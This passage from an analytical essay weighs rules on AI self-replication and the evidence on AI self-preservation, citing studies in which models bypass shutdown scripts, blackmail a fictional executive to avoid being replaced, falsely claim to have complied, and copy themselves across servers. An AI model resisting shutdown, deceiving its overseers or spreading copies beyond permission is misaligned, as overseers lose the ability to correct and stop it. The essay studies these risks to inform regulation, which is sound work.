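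Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, as does the theft or escape of a model's weights. If a model copied its weights to a rented server and harmed nobody, the escape would not count under either provision. The developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

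New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a critical incident is very similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final definition leaves out a provision from an earlier version. As Alston & Bird describe it, developers would have had to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this increased the risk of critical harm. That could have covered an agent that made an unrequested copy of itself, even if no one had been hurt.

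### Developers' own frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the model abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop development. The earliest frameworks were more specific about self-replication than later ones. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware.

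The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the AI companies' frameworks in force in November 2025. Anthropic, then on version 2.2, had replaced its replication threshold with a broader check of how well a model works by itself, which leads to further testing. Google DeepMind, on version 3.0, no longer had a separate replication threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists autonomous replication as a research category, meaning that the company studies it but does not apply the safeguards it uses for risks such as biological weapons.

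SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to keep any self-replicating model off the market, California could enforce that promise. But the company could remove the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Five cases

Applying the rules to particular cases shows how their definitions of self-replication differ. The last row of the table is the case most people have in mind when they call for a ban.

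| Case | Beijing statement (not binding) | EU code of practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person copies an open-weight model | Allowed, because the model is not copying itself | The developer assesses the risk before release | The developer publishes a report at release |
| An agent starts more instances of itself for a task | Forbidden without approval and assistance | The developer assesses the ability | No specific duty |
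| A person trains a model on another model's outputs | Allowed | Only the usual duties for the new model, if it is capable enough | Only the usual duties for the new model, if it is large enough |
| A model designs its successor | Forbidden without approval and assistance | The developer assesses the ability | Large developers assess the risks of using models internally |
| An agent copies itself to a server it has broken into | Forbidden | The developer reports it within five days of learning of it | The developer reports it if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or involves certain kinds of deception |

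No rule in the table stops people from copying a model whose weights are public. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish information about it first. The code's duty to protect a model's weights ends once they are public. Selection can act on these copies even though people make them, so rules that define the danger as self-copying miss a kind of evolution that may already be under way. The "absolute and complete" control over reproduction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want would cover this copying, but it would also end open-weight releases.

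**Starting more instances.** Suppose a coding agent divides a large job among ten copies of itself, which work for an hour and then shut down. The Beijing statement requires explicit approval for this. A user who switched on the feature has arguably given it, but perhaps only in general and not for each copy. If a company ran 100,000 such jobs a day, approving each copy would take a million decisions. Even at ten seconds each, which is too short to examine much, these decisions would occupy about 350 people for eight hours a day.

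A strict ban would stop other useful copying. An agent that manages a company's servers could not move itself off a failing machine or start a second instance when demand rose. A ban on agents that are merely able to copy themselves could rule out most capable open-weight agents, because in the Fudan tests this ability seemed to come with general competence at computer work.

A narrower rule could forbid an agent to put a copy of itself on a computer without permission from the person responsible, or to keep the copy running longer than that person has allowed. This rule would allow the ten temporary helpers but ban the copy on the hacked server. Someone would still have to decide whether a user who tells an agent to keep a website running "whatever happens" has given it permission to copy itself.

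**Training on outputs.** The Beijing rule applies to new systems that an AI creates, so it does not cover a person who trains a student model on a teacher's answers. It would cover an agent that did the training by itself, but only if the student was at least about as capable as the agent. A weaker student would be exempt, although it could inherit unwanted traits through its training data. The EU and the two states define exfiltration in terms of weights. The EU definition also covers "associated assets", but these probably do not include a model's ordinary answers. A lineage could therefore continue for generations without any step that these rules count as copying.

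**Designing a successor** is the hardest case to define, because developers already use AI to write code, produce training data and evaluate new models. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of experts in London in December 2025. The experts noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any limit look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to argue that superficial human oversight is enough, on the grounds that their country has to win the AI race.

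The Beijing statement has the same weakness. A manager who approves a design without understanding it has still given explicit approval, and staff who set up the computers have given assistance. In Harris's model, developers control which programs have successors and still end up with deceptive programs.

Some participants at the London meeting proposed banning models from updating their own weights while in use, so that their abilities could not change faster than people could monitor them. This ban would limit variation rather than copying, so it would cover a single system that keeps changing but never copies itself, which a ban on replication would miss. It would not stop an agent from rewriting its notes and instructions.

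### Enforcement across borders

For enforcement, IDAIS proposed that governments register the most capable models and that developers be required to prove their systems will not cross the red lines. Companies could sell abroad only if an international audit found that their own country's rules met a global standard. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests a treaty, national licensing and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a precedent, it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

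Market access is a strong incentive for a company with customers in many countries. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker, because an inspector can watch a country destroy a tonne of nerve agent but can't tell from the deletion of one copy of a weights file how many others exist.

Laws based on computing power also miss many of the models that can already copy themselves. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. If developers trained a model with 27 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, they would need about

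6 × (27 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a fifteenth of the threshold in SB 53 and below 10^25, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's four-country demonstration, is this size. Experts at the London meeting warned generally that more efficient training methods could make compute thresholds obsolete.

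The chain in the same demonstration took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, five days in the EU and usually 15 days in California, so a report may help prevent the next incident but will come too late to stop a fast one. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out that there is a copy to report.

Someone who releases an agent anonymously has no market to lose and will not file reports. Participants at the London meeting therefore discussed controls on the resources agents need. These included barring advanced models from directly controlling the hardware they run on and from accessing large financial and cloud services, and requiring computing providers to keep logs and disclose large AI workloads. Participants also noted that a capable agent might get around such controls by exploiting a security flaw or persuading a person to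 rent a server for it. A single copy of a 27-billion-weight model needs only one suitable processor, too little to count as a large workload.

Existing criminal law covers part of the problem. In 1990 a US jury convicted Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, of unauthorised access to computers for releasing one of the first internet worms in 1988. The worm's ability to copy itself was not an offence. Similar laws would presumably apply to someone who released an agent that spread by hacking. They would fit less well if the agent earned money honestly and rented its servers, even if its copies were multiplying beyond anyone's control. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would cover that case.

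### The dispute over precaution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want regulation before AI systems start to evolve in earnest. According to the summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels considers it inevitable that AI development will use evolution, probably soon. In their reply to Boudry, the three appeal to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment made well known. As Boudry presents their case, serious experts increasingly share the intuition that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and this justifies acting before there is proof.

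Boudry objects that the principle gives too much weight to the dangers of a new technology and too little to the harm of doing without it. In his view, opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He makes a similar argument about Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and about the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots. He says COVID itself caused far more clots.

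Boudry accepts that AI could be different. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, allows an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are terrible and irreversible. But Boudry doubts that AI experts are the right people to say whether AI poses such a risk. He argues that judging whether a machine would have interests of its own also requires knowing what psychologists and biologists have learned about goals.

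It is hard to tell whether the benefits of a rule against AI self-replication would exceed its costs. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits and would protect against a disaster costing $100 trillion. The rule is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from evolving AI that precisely, so people who agree on the method can still reach opposite conclusions. The comparison also fails if the disaster is human extinction, which has no obvious price.

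The two sides also disagree about the lessons of COVID-19. Boudry doubts Müller and colleagues' suggestion that someone could have listed in advance every route by which such diseases reach humans. He says that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have made new diseases less likely. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems will cause trouble.

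That is a reasonable argument against promising complete protection, but not against regulation, since making an outbreak less likely is still worthwhile. It may even support banning all self-copying agents. If nobody can tell in advance which ones will be dangerous, a ban on only those would be hard to apply.

Boudry endorses his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents "into the wild", because self-replicating machinery can do great damage after enough rounds of competition and selection. His objection to the precautionary principle has little force here, since few people would lose anything valuable from this ban. The ban might have made Spore.fun illegal, since its agents bred on a public network, but it would not have applied to the Fudan and Palisade tests, because the researchers kept the copies on computers they had prepared.

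The remaining disagreement is about how much further the law should go. A ban on release targets a person's decision to release an agent that copies itself, so companies could still use temporary copies, train models on other models' outputs and publish weights. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want controls on the reproduction of evolvable AI in general. Boudry's question about lost benefits is a serious one for that wider rule.

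## Whether AI without evolution would lack a drive to survive

Even if a rule on copying prevented every AI system from reproducing with heritable error, the reassurance would still depend on premise 4, that AI systems which have not evolved will not acquire selfish or survival-seeking traits.

### Intelligence without instincts

The case for premise 4 starts with where animals get their drives. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry traces all goal-directed behaviour in organisms to the spread of genes. Animals that failed to feed or protect themselves left fewer descendants, so those alive today try to stay alive in almost any situation. Exceptions such as the honeybee, which dies when it stings an intruder, fit this account because a worker's death can still help the hive's genes to spread.

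Zador and LeCun make a similar point about dominance in Scientific American. Male elephants fight for rank because only the strongest get to mate, while females have no clear hierarchy. This is better evidence than a comparison between species, since male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent. Zador and LeCun conclude that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

Boudry adds that the word "goal" means something different for an animal than for a chess program. An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next, and it resists attempts to change them. A chess program's goal lasts for one game or even one move, and it doesn't resist when someone switches it off just before checkmate. A chatbot does nothing until somebody sends it a message. Boudry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes AI products made up of dozens of models that run for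 brief tasks and then stop, leaving no lasting entity that could have a drive.

This describes chatbots better than agents. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. The agents in the July 2026 incident pursued goals for days.

### Instrumental convergence

The main objection to premise 4 is that an AI could have reason to preserve itself without having a survival instinct. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has reason to improve itself, protect its goal from change, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means, or instruments.

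Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the argument out in three steps, which in simplified form are:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps operating.
2. Systems with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep operating.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Russell's line about fetching coffee is a short version of this argument. He gave a more precise version in a 2019 online exchange with LeCun and Zador, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is q, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the button alone and 1 if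 it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, however small q is.

LeCun replied that nobody would build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. If its designers subtract a penalty c for harming a person, the robot presses the button only if q is greater than c, so even a modest penalty is enough to stop it. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

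Both replies are weaker for larger jobs. If the remaining work is worth V, pressing is worthwhile whenever qV is greater than c. With a 1 percent chance of a switch-off, a penalty of 30 is far more than is needed to deter pressing during a coffee errand. But a robot with ten years of deliveries ahead, each day's worth 1, has about 3,650 to lose, and 1 percent of that is 36.5, which is more than the penalty.

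The penalty must also cover the right actions. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch, so it would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

The exchange was ultimately about whether designers will choose good objectives. LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective. Russell took the same example as proof that companies put bad objectives into powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not.

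### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that systems will therefore seek it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might accept shutdown for similar reasons.

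A request to shut down can also change which option a system prefers. Similarly, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. If a system gives weight to what people want, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most possible reward functions. The intuition is that staying on can lead to many outcomes, while being off is only one. If a system can end up in any of ten states, one of them "off", and its goal ranks the ten at random, "off" has a one in ten chance of coming first.

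However, training does not produce goals at random. Thorstad makes this objection to a later theorem, which assumes that every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one.

He also points out that a system could resist shutdown in some situations without going so far as to cause a catastrophe. These are serious objections to arguments from instrumental convergence to human extinction. They do less to defend premise 4, which is false if AI systems that never evolved resist shutdown for any reason.

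### Goals that allow for shutdown

Boudry thinks designers can avoid the problem by making goals conditional and limited in time. A system would pursue its goal only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and resisting shutdown would reduce its reward to zero. This works in Russell's example, because pressing the button is now worth 0 and leaving it alone is still worth 1 − q.

Developers shape a language model's goals by rewarding behaviour rather than writing the goals as a formula, so the model may learn goals slightly different from the ones they intended. For example, an agent rewarded for opening chests kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.

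Thorstad describes an attempt to train something close to Boudry's condition. Carissa Cullen and colleagues rewarded simple agents in small grid worlds for having no preference between shorter and longer runs, and the agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad worries that this training makes agents perform worse. In one example, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends the game from two steps to five, but an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time.

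The simplest way to add Boudry's condition to a language model is to put it in the instructions. Shutdown experiments have tested how well that works.

### Tests with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions also asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 percent.

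Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, no instruction about it | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown outranks the task, and how to comply | 100% |
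| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, including saving work or submitting answers early. They concluded that the model had misjudged which of two instructions mattered more. In some runs, the model treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle in its written reasoning.

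The last three rows are good evidence against a strong drive to survive in that model. They do not rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of complying 1,000 times in a row. The results also match what instrumental convergence predicts for a system with one job. Gemini resisted shutdown when it could prevent the task from being finished and complied once the task was over, like LeCun's robot after it has delivered the coffee.

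### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email agents in a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier Claude models did this in up to 96 percent of runs.

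The result of one variation of Anthropic's blackmail experiment is hard to explain by instrumental convergence. As a reader's comment on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* points out, Anthropic found that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities as they did. That replacement would do the job at least as well, so a system whose only goal was to get the job done would have no reason to resist. Some of the models' reasoning expressed distrust of the description of the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

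Boudry argues that the models were continuing a story. The scenario strongly suggested blackmail, and in it sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) is similarly sceptical about a test in which a model could copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had cited the test as evidence that AI models "want to survive like we do." The article points out that the fictional email in the test explained at length the reasons for the shutdown, and even how the model might copy itself.

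Later findings about the blackmail test partly support Boudry. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human writing, and that later training did not remove it. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the rate from 65 to 19 percent. If stories about good AI reduce the behaviour, other stories plausibly helped to cause it.

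But the same history counts against Krier's further claim that such behaviours are not properties of the models. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on a test where Opus 4 reached 96 percent, so the scenario cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4 also used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said the situation was a test. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along, though a character in a story would also treat the story as real.

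### Traits learned from people

Even if Boudry is right about the story, premise 4 still fails. Zador and LeCun are correct that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, but the people who wrote the training text did. Their writing has many characters who lie, bargain and fight to stay alive, and a model can learn to produce such behaviour from them without having evolved itself. Boudry accepts that models can imitate human lying and manipulation, and that later training may not remove all of it.

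Rewards could have a similar effect. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding, which mostly rewards correct final answers, teaches models to work around obstacles. A model trained this way may also work around a shutdown script that would stop it from finishing its task.

People might also deliberately give an AI a drive to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity, and well-meaning people who want a more human-like companion. A single model could acquire this drive in any of these ways, and a ban on copying would not prevent any of them.

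### A wider test in 2026

Newer models still show some of this behaviour. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 simulated situations. In each, a simulated person left the model with a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement, or report its own mistake. AI judges rated what the model said and did, and a program checked its recorded actions.

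Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so training apparently matters a great deal. In 70 percent of the runs where agents resisted, or about 18 percent of all runs, the outcome the person needed did not happen.

These figures include some fairly mild conduct, such as arguing for an alternative or handing the decision back to the person, which many users would welcome. Zhang and colleagues also designed the situations to put pressure on the agent, so ordinary use should produce lower rates. More worryingly, in 43 percent of the cases of resistance, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

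Progress on one kind of misbehaviour does not guarantee progress on others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several developers misbehaved in other ways in simulated work.

### Apparent and real deception

Boudry would call those false promises only apparent deception. In biology, he argues, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth does not understand that its wing markings mislead, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. Once a language model is in use, its spread does not depend on misleading people, so in his view the deception serves no interest of the model's.

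This definition is narrow because it excludes lies that don't benefit the liar, such as deceiving a pursuer to protect a stranger. The claim about spread also fits a single finished model better than a series of releases, because selection across releases can favour versions that mislead their testers, as in Harris's model.

For someone relying on the agent, the definition makes little difference. If an agent falsely reports that it has shut down a faulty system, the system is still running. Boudry largely agrees about the practical side. He says that role-play with the same effects as deception is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

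### Motive and effect

An agent that disables its off switch to finish a report is as hard to stop as one that disables it to survive. Because the immediate harm depends on what an agent does, Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour and treat the agent's stated reasons as separate information.

Knowing an agent's motive helps to predict what it will do next and to choose a remedy. An agent that cares only about its task should give way to a successor that will do the task equally well, or stop willingly when the work is finished. An agent playing a role should stop when the cues change. An agent with a lasting drive to survive would do none of these things, and if someone blocked one way out, it would look for another.

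Zhang and colleagues found signs of more than one pattern of resistance. Only one change, replacing the threat of deletion with a less severe one, reduced resistance in which agents cited their own fate. Four other changes reduced resistance in which they cited the task.

Readers and researchers argued about this under Google DeepMind's post. A member of the team distinguished a model that resists because of its current task from one that seeks to preserve itself in general. They considered the first much easier to control, because clear instructions can override it. A reader replied that a model that concluded anew in every session that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive.

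The researcher is right about models that obey the overriding instruction, and the evidence so far suggests that most models in the shutdown tests do. The reader's view holds only for those that ignore it. But someone has to give the instruction, and it has to cover whatever the agent might do, including things nobody asked for, such as the break-ins of July 2026.

### How much a limit on copying would address

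A successful limit on self-copying would help with some routes to harm and leave others untouched:

| Route to harm | Would the limit help? |
|---|---|
| Escaped agents copy themselves, and selection favours those that are hardest to remove | Yes, it would prevent the process from starting |
| An agent copies itself elsewhere to survive a shutdown | Yes, switching off the original would still work |
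| An agent delays or disables shutdown on the computer where it already runs | No |
| Developers or users keep choosing models that deceive them or are hard to give up | No, because people make the copies |
| People hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back | No |
| Criminals use AI to attack others | Only if the attack depends on AI that spreads by itself |

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe doesn't depend on reproduction either. Thorstad quotes a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with six premises, none of which involves reproduction. They run from the claim that powerful AI agents will become possible to the claim that some will seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity.

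Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including autonomous replication. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies they had on it produced conflicting results, and the evidence for self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. They also cover only models up to mid-2025, before the Palisade agents copied themselves across four countries, so the evidence for replication is now stronger. But the other seven properties could still lead to loss of control even if no AI ever copied itself.

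The limit does more than this count suggests, because copying could make a rare trait common. Suppose a thousand escaped agents receive an order to shut down and 40 refuse. If those 40 refused because of something in their notes or weights that the others lacked, and they then copied themselves, every copy would carry it. If all thousand were identical and the 40 refused by chance, their copies would refuse only about 4 percent of the time. A limit on copying prevents the first outcome, although the original 40 would still be running.

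Nobody can calculate exactly how much of the total risk comes from self-copying AI, but a figure well below half seems reasonable, since most of the routes above need only a capable system that people have built, copied and put to work. If the share were a fifth, which is a guess, and a limit on self-copying prevented three-quarters of that, the limit would remove 15 percent of the total risk.
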